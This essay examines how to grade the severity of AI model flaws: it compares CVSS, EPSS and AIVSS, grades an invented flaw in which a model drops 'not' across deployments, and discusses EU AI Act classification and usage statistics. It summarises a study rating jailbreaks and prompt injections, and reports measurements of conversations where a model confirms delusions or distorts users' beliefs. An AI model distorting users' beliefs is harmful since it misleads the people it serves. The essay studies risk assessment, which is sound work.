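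Stenberg (2025), in *CVSS is dead to us*, argues that CVSS may work when analysts know exactly how people use a product, but that one score can't fit a library with billions of installations. He also doubts that agency staff can understand the products behind more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities a year. A wrong score matters because scanning software raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set level, and some contracts require a fix within a fixed number of days. Stenberg would prefer every user or distributor to set scores for their own uses.

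Defenders of CVSS replied that this is how the system is supposed to work. heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* reports that several critics see the base score as only a foundation, which organisations adjust too rarely. In the comments on Stenberg's post, a member of FIRST's CVSS committee conceded that analysts sometimes make mistakes and said the committee was discussing how library maintainers could publish separate scores for different platforms. Another reader asked how the curl team could trust its own guesses when it has no control over how people use the software. The objection is fair, because a low grade doesn't reduce the risk to the few users whose login file contains the entry that makes them vulnerable.

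Both sides agree that each use needs its own score, and Stenberg told the committee member that the main problem was how people use CVSS. They disagree about which score should apply before anyone has assessed the use, and FIRST's rules favour the pessimists. The analyst has to assume the configuration that the attack needs, so the rarity of that login file cannot lower curl's score, which may be how the flaw reached 9.1. One reader suggested picking a random vulnerability in unfamiliar software and filling in the CVSS calculator. Someone who thinks "probably not" at each question gets a low score, while someone who thinks "possibly" gets the highest. With so little information, an analyst cannot tell a credible outcome from a merely possible one.

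### Estimating which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It does not measure severity. EPSS uses a statistical model trained on records of real attacks, and bases its estimate on features of the vulnerability, such as whether anyone has published code that exploits it. CVELogic's *CVE-2024-11053* (2024) lists an EPSS estimate of 1.40% for the curl password flaw.

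A team with hundreds of vulnerabilities scored critical can use these estimates to decide which to deal with first. But each estimate covers exploitation anywhere, so it does not measure a particular hospital's chance of being attacked. A yearly threshold for all uses of a model combined has the same limitation.

An equivalent for AI errors would be hard to build because it needs data that is hard to collect. Security software can recognise many attacks by the traces they leave, but when an AI summary drops a "not", the error is found only if somebody compares the summary with the original.

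### Scoring attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing scoring systems can rank attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks from published research, eight from each of seven types. The types included jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which slip malicious instructions into its input. They had three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rate every attack under four systems, then checked the reasoning and averaged the ratings.

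They used a version of CVSS older than 4.0 and three other systems. DREAD averages five ratings, including damage and ease of exploitation. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to determine how urgently a supplier should produce a fix, from "defer" to "immediate".

Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the ratings varied too little to distinguish the attacks. For example, 55 of the 56 attacks had the same CVSS rating, "network", for how the attacker reaches the system. The final grades give a more mixed result. The table shows in how many of the 1,540 possible pairs each scoring system grades one attack above the other.

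| System | Grades of the 56 attacks | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Risk Rating | 14 critical, 29 high, 13 medium | 965 (63%) |
| CVSS | 2 critical, 32 high, 22 medium | 812 (53%) |
| DREAD | 34 high, 22 medium | 748 (49%) |
| SSVC | 47 immediate, 8 scheduled, 1 defer | 431 (28%) |

Only SSVC comes close to saturation. The CVSS grades rank about half of the pairs, and the underlying scores, which run from 5.3 to 9.3, rank about nine in ten. But small differences between those scores are not very reliable. Four of the jailbreaks have identical CVSS ratings and should therefore have identical scores, but three have 7.5 and one has 7.1. When GPT-4o gave two attacks the same OWASP ratings, the researchers asked it for "distinct" evaluations and it changed some of the ratings, so part of the variation may come from the prompting.

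The SSVC result is the least reliable of the four. Before the main study, Mansour Bahar and Wazan tried their method on nine ordinary software vulnerabilities that already had official ratings. The models matched all the CVSS ratings for seven of the nine vulnerabilities, but matched all the SSVC ratings for only one.

Clustered scores also do not prove that a scale has failed, because the attacks may be about equally severe. The researchers chose from published attacks, and weak attacks are seldom published. A better test would include some attacks that experts agree are trivial and check whether they receive low scores.

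A more basic problem is that CVSS measures only three kinds of damage, and some harms from AI don't fit them well. A jailbroken model that gives out dangerous advice has lost no data and is still running, so an analyst has to force the harm into one of the three. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that new scoring systems rate effects such as misinformation and loss of trust, consider which model is under attack, offer more levels for each rating, and include how often an attack succeeds. A jailbreak that usually fails may still work if the attacker keeps trying.

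FIRST lets anyone extend CVSS in this way by adding a group of ratings for a particular field, provided that they leave the existing ratings unchanged and keep the final score between 0 and 10. In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its guidance on web security, began work on an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that also starts from CVSS. It combines a CVSS base score with a second score for an AI agent's traits, such as how much the agent can do without approval, which tools it can use and whether it keeps a memory between tasks.

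These traits affect severity, but most of them belong to a product. The invented model has no tools or long-term memory until a customer adds them. AIVSS therefore suits a finished agent better than the model inside it, whose developer would still have to assume a reasonable worst case.

### Errors without an attacker

CVSS rates what attackers can do, but the invented model drops a "not" on its own, which weakens the case for assuming the worst. An attacker looks for the installation where a flaw does the most damage and can try again after a failure, so a security analyst has good reason to expect unfavourable circumstances. A model's accidental errors will usually happen somewhere harmless. A panel that copied the pessimistic defaults of CVSS would therefore exaggerate the danger of such errors unless it also recorded how often they occur. However, most software vulnerabilities do no harm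 because nobody exploits them, while a model's errors reach users even if nobody discovers the flaw.

Two-stage scoring carries over well. The developer would publish a first grade for the dropped "not" and state its assumptions, such as that readers act on a summary without looking at the original. The film site could then grade the flaw minimal for its own product, a hospital with weak checks could grade it catastrophic, and both grades would stand. A new customer would add a second-stage grade without changing the developer's, unless the customer's product revealed a worse case that the developer should reasonably have considered. Grading this way comes much closer to being bounded than taking the maximum over all uses.

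The developer could also use the stopping rule. It can be confident that a reader will receive the opposite of what the document says, but it does not know who the reader is, so it would stop tracing consequences there, as the analyst does at the stolen password. The hospital knows that a family doctor receives the letter and will normally follow it, so it can trace the consequences further.

A first grade of this kind would measure how badly an output misleads its reader. The dropped "not" would probably rank above the wrong date, and the wrong date above the misspelling, instead of all three getting the top grade. But the developer's grade would no longer account for the patient's death, so a customer who read only that grade could miss it.

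A zero score is harder to justify for a model than for a library. Programmers can search a product's code to see whether it ever calls a library's faulty function. If a model mishandles the word "not", there is no separate function that a product could avoid calling, so even a company that uses the model only for translation would have to run tests to find out whether the flaw affects its product.

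Most of the benefit depends on the second stage, which many CVSS users skip. If a hospital never grades the flaw itself, the developer's grade will apply to the discharge letters as well as the film reviews. To grade the flaw, the hospital must first describe how it uses the model in enough detail to show which outcomes are credible there.

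## Grading within a stated deployment context

A panel could also grade a model's failures only after someone names the deployment, and keep the grades for different deployments separate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues for a similar approach, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish a flaw, which is a condition of the system, from the situation that exposes the flaw to the outside world. An incident requires both and is either a near-miss or a harm event. The invented model's tendency to drop "not" is a flaw wherever the model runs, and a family doctor about to act on a discharge letter is a situation that can expose it. Wei and Heim were designing reporting systems, not severity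 scales, but on their account a flaw has no severity of its own, so a grade has to apply to a flaw and a situation together.

### What the description has to fix

Grading requires a description of the deployment that specifies seven facts, so "We use it in a hospital" is not enough. The table gives these facts for a hypothetical hospital.

| Fact | What the panel needs to know | Entry for the hospital's discharge letters |
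|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model produces, and from what | A letter to the family doctor, from the ward's notes |
| Users | Who operates the model, and what they know | Hospital doctors who have treated the patient |
| People affected | Who could come to harm | Patients, many of them old and on several drugs |
| Permissions | What the model can do without approval | Draft text only; it cannot send letters or change prescriptions |
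| Human checks | Who compares the output with the source, and how much time they have | The signing doctor reads the letter with the notes open |
| Safeguards | Which other measures catch or limit an error | A clinic tests the patient's blood within days |
| Reach of the output | Who receives it, and how long they rely on it | Family doctor, pharmacist and patient, for months |

The people affected need their own entry because they are often not the users. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed someone other than the user. Public reports are a skewed sample, but the point holds for the discharge letter because the patient never uses the model.

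When a report did not show whether anyone came to harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. In one incident a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong. If a panel does the same, blank entries will raise the grade, as they do in CVSS.

The entry for human checks is the easiest to fill in too generously, because a check can exist on paper and still do little to prevent harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes voice recognition software that the testing company ETS used to catch people sitting English tests on behalf of others. Two employees had to agree before ETS ruled a test invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which was reason to doubt the software, yet the reviewers ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The British government then cancelled visas based on those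 rulings. A human check also requires enough time to act. US road safety investigators found many crashes in which driver-assistance software had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

### The dropped "not" in four deployments

Khlaaf adapted her four-grade severity scale from a US military standard and earlier work on code-writing models. *Catastrophic* includes any death. *Critical* includes errors with consequences for many people and considerable financial loss. *Major* covers injuries or consequential errors that affect a few people, and moderate financial loss. *Minor* covers errors that do no lasting harm. The deployments below are invented.

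| Deployment | Sentence that loses its "not" | Conditions | Worst credible outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal email | "I'm not free on Saturday" | The user can open the original message; the model cannot reply | A wasted journey | Minor |
| Legal document review | "The tenant may not end the lease early" | A lawyer relies on summaries for small leases and reads large ones in full | A client signs a lease and has to pay rent on an office it no longer needs | Major |
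| Hospital discharge notes | "Do not restart the blood thinner" | As in the previous table | The patient takes a few doses and has a bleed that doctors can treat | Major |
| Emergency dispatch | "He is not breathing" | The dispatcher sees only the summary and sets the ambulance's priority within seconds | The ambulance arrives too late and the patient dies | Catastrophic |

The hospital's grade is the most debatable. A blood thinner can kill within days, but for that to happen the signing doctor would have to miss the mistake with the notes open, and the patient would then have to bleed fatally before the blood test. The panel judges it unreasonable to expect both, and another panel might disagree. But their disagreement would at least be about one ward's doctors and one clinic's appointments, which both panels could check.

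Changing a single fact can move each of these grades.

| Deployment | Fact that changes | New grade |
|---|---|---|
| Personal email | Permissions: the model can now pay bills, and reads "do not pay the deposit yet" as an instruction to pay | Major |
| Legal document review | Reach: a buyer relies on the summaries to price 3,000 leases | Critical |
| Hospital discharge notes | Human checks: busy doctors sign the letters without opening the notes | Catastrophic |
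| Emergency dispatch | Task: the model summarises calls a month later, for the archive | Minor |

The last change is the most instructive because the customer, the industry and the sentence all stay the same. A panel that graded by industry would have put the archive summaries in the top grade along with the live ones. The two differ in whether somebody acts on the summary before anyone can correct it.

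This kind of grading meets both conditions for bounded grading, at least in the example. The grades spread over the scale, and a new customer in emergency dispatch does not change the email grade.

### The operational design domain

The proposal borrows the term *operational design domain* from the engineering of self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which designers intend an automated system to work properly. Khlaaf gives the example of a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather, and notes that this is no evidence that it is safe on city streets or in a storm. An operational design domain is similar to the FAA's system state, except that the designers choose the domain and commit to keeping the car inside it.

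Khlaaf argues that the lack of a stated deployment domain has made the risks of general-purpose models "intractable" to evaluate, because the models have too many applications. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a model for every conceivable task.

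Her version of the domain for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system or interface through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards they find. She also divides "human in the loop" into nine roles borrowed from legal scholars, ranging from correcting the system's mistakes to serving as a "warm body".

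Even when the deployment context is stated, graders need a rule for how far to trace a hazard's consequences. One of Khlaaf's own entries describes a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples. She grades this hazard critical, tracing the consequences only as far as the wrong diagnosis. Skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in the catastrophic grade, so a panel that went on to consider the untreated cancer would have graded the same description one step higher.

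Engineers can give a car rain sensors so that it can hand over control or stop when the weather leaves its operating domain, but a language model receives text, which may not reveal whether the reader is a dispatcher or an archivist. Ryan and McDermid (2024) note in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that many recent standards for autonomous systems ask for a detailed operating domain, and that these descriptions rest on people's understanding of how conditions vary. People can leave out a variation that affects the system. For example, a hospital might describe its notes as "clinical English" without mentioning that some of its doctors write "no" as a zero with a line through it.

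### Parts that engineers assess against assumed uses

Carmakers' suppliers face a smaller version of the model developer's problem, since a company that sells a microcontroller or a communications package does not know which car will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, lets the supplier assess such a part as a *safety element out of context*. Despite the name, the supplier assumes a context and assesses the part against it.

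*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, explains how this works for software. In a safety manual, the supplier records the safety requirements it assumes the car will place on the part and its *assumptions of use*, the conditions it expects the carmaker to meet. The supplier also collects evidence that the part satisfies the assumed requirements.

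The company that builds the part into a vehicle must then derive its own safety requirements from the actual car, compare them with the assumed ones, and confirm that the assumptions of use hold. If either check fails, the supplier's evidence doesn't apply to that car, and the part is unsuitable unless the company adds its own safety measures. ZVEI warns that companies can easily overlook the work this involves.

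A model developer could write a manual of the same kind. For summaries, one assumption of use might be that a qualified person checks every medication instruction against the source. The hospital in the first table meets that assumption, but the dispatcher in the second could not meet it in the seconds available.

The comparison is too favourable to AI in two respects. Suppliers verify their parts more rigorously when a failure could do more harm, but Khlaaf observes that many of the techniques they use, such as formal verification, do not carry over to machine learning. ISO 26262 also allows a part to include functions that a particular car doesn't need if the carmaker can ensure they stay inactive, for example by monitoring which functions the software calls. As with the faulty function in a software library, there is no equivalent check for a model.

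### Intended purpose in European law

The EU's AI Act relies on a similar idea. The *intended purpose* of an AI system is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that the provider could still expect. A plausible example is a lawyer pasting a client's contract into an email summariser. A panel could adopt both terms and grade the flaw once for the intended purpose and again for any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

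A system's intended purpose helps determine whether the law classifies it as high-risk and imposes heavier duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general-purpose system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service does not exclude it from the intended purpose if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

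This is the legal version of the argument that nearly every error gets the top grade. A system without a stated context falls into the stricter class because of the worst thing people might foreseeably do with it. The Commission's remedy is the same as the one discussed here. A provider can avoid the stricter class by describing a narrower use and keeping to it in everything it publishes.

The legal class is different from a severity grade, however, and one can change without the other. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, mentions emergency services among them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification*, human checks do not affect the class because they do not change what a system is for. In the hospital example, human checks moved the grade from major to catastrophic.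 Both approaches make sense. The law uses the class to decide who must have human oversight, so it would be circular to let that oversight lower the class.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. The amendment did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The guidelines on classification are a draft from 19 May 2026, which the Commission opened for comment until 23 July, according to the law firm PLMJ. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative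 interpretation of the Act.

### Whether context matters more than capability

In a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm from AI systems has so far correlated "only weakly" with capability. She names the context, manner and governance of design, testing and deployment as a stronger influence. Her finding supports having a panel grade a system from a description of its deployment rather than from a benchmark score alone.

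In the study, Hoffmann derived six ways in which AI causes harm from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents. Failures of the AI itself, such as errors and biased output, contributed to 89 of the sampled incidents, more than any other cause. Many of her examples involve simple systems with one purpose. A gunshot detector in Chicago sent police out about 70 times a day, doubling the number of dispatches. Officers therefore took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number, a harm that did not require the detector to malfunction.

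The word "correlates" is too strong, because Hoffmann did not calculate a correlation. Outsiders usually can't tell which model was involved in an incident. For 48 of the 200 incidents in the random sample, she could not establish whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. The database also relies on press reports and does not count the systems that caused no trouble. Simple systems may appear so often mainly because organisations have used them for longer.

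The finding also dates from October 2025 and concerns whether harm happens, not how bad it could get. Models that act for long periods without supervision could strengthen the link between capability and harm. Still, the examples show that a weak system deployed in the wrong setting can do serious harm, so a capability score cannot replace a description of the deployment.

### Who can see the context and who can see the flaw

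The proposal needs someone who knows both the flaw and the deployment, and often no one does. A developer that sells access to its model sees, at most, the requests. It may not know that a request comes from a dispatch centre, and it will rarely learn whether the dispatcher reads the summary or listens to the caller.

The hospital has the opposite difficulty. With one dropped "not" per 10,000 letters and 20,000 letters a year, as assumed earlier, it can expect two such errors a year. If it tests the model on 1,000 letters before buying it, it has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Across 5,000 hospitals there would be some 10,000 errors a year, and the pattern would be easy to spot if all the reports went to one place.

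Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. Errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy produced wrong results for more than 19% of them. People complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. An error rate of one in 10,000 would be even easier for both to miss.

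General assistants pose a further problem because one session may cross several contexts. Somebody might ask an assistant to summarise a message from a tennis club, then a lease, then their father's hospital discharge letter. If the panel grades the whole session by its most serious request, it is taking a maximum again, and the grades saturate again. Grading each request separately avoids this, but a person or a system then has to recognise that the third request is medical.

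Even the email product in the example could cause more harm than its grade suggests, because people also email about serious matters. A carer might write "I have not given Dad his insulin", and if the summary dropped the "not", a user who trusted it would not give the insulin either. The panel could reply that "messages about care" are a separate deployment, but the same product handles both kinds of message. A context description works well for a tool that does one job, but badly when users decide what the tool is for.

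The European Commission's draft guidelines partly address tasks that depend on one another. According to Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, they treat several connected AI systems, including cooperating agents, as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. By the same reasoning, a panel could grade linked tasks together and unrelated ones separately. If the assistant summarised the discharge letter and then ordered the father's tablets, both steps would get one grade, and the tennis message would get its own.

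### Profiles, reports and two grades

A developer could adapt the car industry's method to grade flaws without knowing its customers. It would write a limited number of *assumed-use profiles*, each filling in the seven facts, and grade every flaw under each profile. For 100 flaws and 20 profiles, it would need 2,000 grades, compared with five million if it graded separately for each of 50,000 products. It would not need to add or change any grades for a new customer that fits an existing profile. A customer that fits none would have to assess its own use or add safeguards until it fits one.

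The profiles would work best if the developer built them around the facts that changed the grades in the example: how soon somebody acts on the output, who checks it first, what the model is allowed to do on its own and how many people depend on the result. "Reader acts within seconds, nobody checks" is a more useful profile than "emergency services", which would cover both the live calls and the archive. A developer that left out its harshest plausible profile would grade the flaw too low, even if it handled the other profiles carefully.

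Profiles only help if the developer tells customers about known flaws and the conditions that bring them out, and customers report near-misses along with the relevant facts about their deployment. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, expect knowledge about AI incidents to be scattered along the supply chain, and recommend collecting it from many kinds of people. They cite a study estimating that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

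A legal duty to report could backfire if it came with penalties. Wei and Heim warn that organisations will not volunteer information to a regulator that may fine them for it, and that systems designed for learning therefore rarely work well for assigning blame. If a hospital told the developer that its doctors sign letters unread, it would be disclosing the fact that matters most to the grade, but a patient's lawyer could use the same admission against it.

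The developer and the deployer could also keep separate grades, much as software maintainers and their users do in two-stage scoring. The developer would use its grades, one for each profile, to guide repairs to the model. The hospital would use its own grade to decide whether to keep using the tool, add a check or switch it off. If the hospital grades the dropped "not" as catastrophic because its doctors are overworked, it can act that afternoon, whereas a repair to the model might take months.

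European law can already give a company the legal duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a dispatch centre could take on these duties by turning an office assistant into a tool for ranking emergency calls. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how these responsibilities pass along the supply chain.

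The division does not work without a second organisation. Hoffmann points out that OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and that the people who talk to it are just its users. Someone pasting in their father's hospital discharge letter is not expected to write a context description first. For such a product, the developer has to be responsible for both grades, and it can choose sensible profiles only if it knows roughly what people ask the model to do.

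## Grading from usage statistics

A developer that runs its own assistant can find out what people ask the model to do, because the conversations pass through its servers. A panel could use that information to decide which contexts to count, and leave out those in which people hardly ever use the model. The FAA gives its own panels similar advice when it recommends statistical data for separating credible outcomes from merely possible ones. For an AI model the proposal has four steps:

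1. Sort a sample of conversations into kinds of use.
2. Estimate what share of all use each kind makes up.
3. Grade the flaw's severity in each kind.
4. Choose a cut-off, and give the flaw the highest grade that it reaches or exceeds in at least that share of use.

In symbols, let g(f, c) be the grade of flaw f in context c, as before, and let w(c) be that context's share of use. The share of use in which the flaw reaches grade s or worse is:

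E(s) = the sum of w(c) over all contexts where g(f, c) ≥ s

The overall grade is the highest s for which E(s) is at least the cut-off. As the cut-off approaches zero, this rule becomes taking the maximum over all contexts, which gave nearly every flaw the top grade.

### The dropped "not" at four cut-offs

The shares below are invented, and the grades are on Khlaaf's scale.

| What people summarise | Share of summaries | Grade of a dropped "not" |
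|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, news and other light reading | 60% | Minor |
| Email | 34.5% | Minor |
| Leases and contracts, one at a time | 5% | Major |
| Leases and contracts, in bulk for a buyer | 0.45% | Critical |
| Hospital letters that doctors sign without opening the notes | 0.04% | Catastrophic |
| Live emergency calls | 0.01% | Catastrophic |

Adding the shares from the bottom up gives 0.05% for catastrophic, 0.5% for critical or worse and 5.5% for major or worse.

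| Cut-off | What the panel finds | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Major or worse covers only 5.5% | Minor |
| 1% | Critical or worse covers only 0.5% | Major |
| 0.1% | Catastrophic covers only 0.05% | Critical |
| 0.01% | Catastrophic covers 0.05% | Catastrophic |

The flaw can get any grade on the scale depending on the cut-off, and the data provide no basis for choosing one. If people ask for 10 billion summaries a year, even a cut-off of 0.1% ignores five million in which a missing "not" could kill somebody.

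The panel has to add the shares together before it applies the cut-off, as it must with separate routes to the same death. Otherwise it could lower a grade just by dividing the kinds of use more finely. At a cut-off of 0.045%, for example, neither the hospital letters nor the emergency calls would count on their own.

This method does well on one condition of bounded grading, since no grade changes if use grows tenfold and the mix stays the same. But a change in the mix can lower a grade without making anyone safer. Suppose the developer launches a free app for summarising news, and total use grows tenfold while the number of hospital letters, emergency calls and contracts stays the same. The catastrophic share falls from 0.05% to 0.005%, so at a cut-off of 0.01% the grade drops from catastrophic to critical, although just as many patients are at risk.

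### How developers measure use

The published statistics come mainly from two companies, and both try to avoid having people read private conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a tool introduced in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) and now called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes questions, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The tool counts the answers to questions that have a fixed set of options. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers and Claude writes a description of each group. The researcher sees only the descriptions and counts, and the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.

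Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses continuous sampling, while earlier editions each used seven days of data. It sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 categories. Explanations account for 17% of conversations in the chat and Cowork products, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. Analyses and summaries make up 6% of work conversations.

The report also shows why one week of data is not enough. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A panel that sampled only May could exclude tax advice as too rare and miss the days when an error would do the most damage. Within a week, personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions.

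OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026. Under the method that OpenAI published with the first version, software removes personal details from 100,000 messages a month and other models classify the messages. OpenAI then adds random noise to the totals, a technique called *differential privacy*, so that nobody can learn much about any single message from the published figures.

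The published categories, however, are too broad for grading. The classifier has a label for summaries and arguments, but the public data merge it with fiction, translation and editing under "Writing", so a sonnet and a discharge letter can fall in the same category. OpenAI also combines rare work activities into an "Other" group, partly for privacy. A panel would need the finer data, which only the developer has.

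Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups studied their own questions, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford University group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Most of that work is presumably far from lethal, but the finding is a reason not to assume that serious uses are a tiny fraction of the total. The group also found that people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word, which gives them a chance to notice errors.

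### Two measurements of rare conversations

Developers have already measured some kinds of conversation that are rare enough to test a cut-off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to distort what a user believes, replace the user's moral judgements with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. This is closer to a hazard than to a harm, because they rated what a conversation could do to somebody.

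A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds. Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, was the most common at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. A panel would therefore exclude all three kinds if its cut-off were 0.1% and include them all if it were 0.01%. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

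The rates differed greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development. Software development, the safest subject, made up about 40% of use, so an average over all conversations mostly reflects that subject.

The other measurement comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that is about 560,000 people. The same signs appear in 0.01% of messages. With a cut-off of 0.05%, the panel would count such emergencies only if it measured users rather than messages.

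Neither figure measures how often harm occurs. OpenAI's figure describes the users' condition, and the model may have answered them well. The potential that Sharma and colleagues measured may not lead to harm, although they also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief.

Both estimates also depend heavily on the classifier. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably, and that catching a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms. In the study of Claude, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

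With the invented shares, false alarms could change the grade. Suppose a classifier finds every hospital letter and emergency call but also mislabels one in 1,000 of the other summaries, such as the plot of a medical drama, as catastrophic. The measured catastrophic share would be about 0.15% instead of 0.05%. At a cut-off of 0.1%, these false alarms would move the flaw from critical to catastrophic.

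### What an empty sample can rule out

If a use or an outcome never appears in n independent samples, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/n. This bound, known as the *rule of three*, also applies to failure-free tests. It limits what a panel can infer about whether a use or an outcome is credible from its absence in a large sample.

Finding no cases in 1.5 million samples therefore still allows a rate of 3/1,500,000, or two per million. That rate would produce two million cases in a trillion (10¹²) uses. The panel has shown only that a sample of this size cannot exclude two million cases with 95% confidence, not that they exist.

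Sharma and colleagues found no conversation among 1.5 million in which a user had demonstrably adopted a moral judgement that was not their own. They caution that this does not mean it never happened, since they could detect it only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. If one affected user in 100 did so, the 1.5 million conversations would provide only as much evidence as 15,000 in which every case was detected, and the upper bound on the rate would rise from two per million to two per 10,000.

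The rule is more encouraging for estimating shares of use. If a panel samples 30,000 conversations and finds no emergency calls, it can conclude that such calls make up less than 0.01% of use. In a sample of 250,000, a kind of use with a true share of 0.05% would appear about 125 times, which is enough to estimate the share to within about a fifth. Sampling error is thus a minor problem at cut-offs like those in the example, but a serious one at one in a billion, where the panel would need three billion conversations.

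But the panel has to know that the count was zero. Anthropic's tool drops small groups before researchers see the results, so a use that is missing from the published data may have appeared in the sample several times. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company plans to raise the minimum group size substantially to protect privacy, which will make the published data less informative about rare uses.

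A developer can run tests for contexts that are too rare to study in ordinary traffic. OpenAI does this for mental health, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations selected because they were likely to produce bad answers. Similar tests on discharge letters would measure how often the model drops a "not", though they wouldn't measure how many such letters people ask it to write.

### A curve instead of a single grade

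The panel could also drop the cut-off and report how often outcomes reach or exceed each grade. The result is an *exceedance curve*, which insurers use to describe losses from storms and earthquakes. It plots frequency against severity, and it falls from left to right because fewer outcomes reach the higher grades.

To draw a useful curve for a flaw, the panel needs to know how often the flaw appears in each context and how often it leads to harm, as well as the shares of use. Shares of use alone could give the same E(s) for misspellings, wrong dates and dropped "nots", because all three occur in the same hospital letters.

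Suppose the model drops a "not" from one in 10,000 of its 10 billion summaries a year. That makes a million errors. With the shares in the example, 50,000 of them are in single contracts, 4,500 in bulk contracts and 500 in hospital letters or emergency calls. If one in 100 of the errors in each group leads to the worst credible outcome for its context, the developer can expect 500 major outcomes, 45 critical ones and five deaths a year. The first row of the table gives running totals of these counts, starting with the most severe. The figures in all three rows are invented.

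| Flaw | Major or worse, per year | Critical or worse, per year | Catastrophic, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops "not" | 550 | 50 | 5 |
| Gets dates wrong | 2,000 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Misspells words | 100 | 2 | 0.01 |

All three flaws can kill, so a worst-credible grade would be the same for each. The curves show that the misspellings do less harm than the other two flaws at every grade, so fixing them can wait. Choosing between the other two is harder, because wrong dates cause more harm in total but dropped "nots" cause more deaths. The developer has to decide how much more a death should count than lesser harms. The news app would no longer lower any grade, because extra film reviews and headlines do not reduce the number of deaths.

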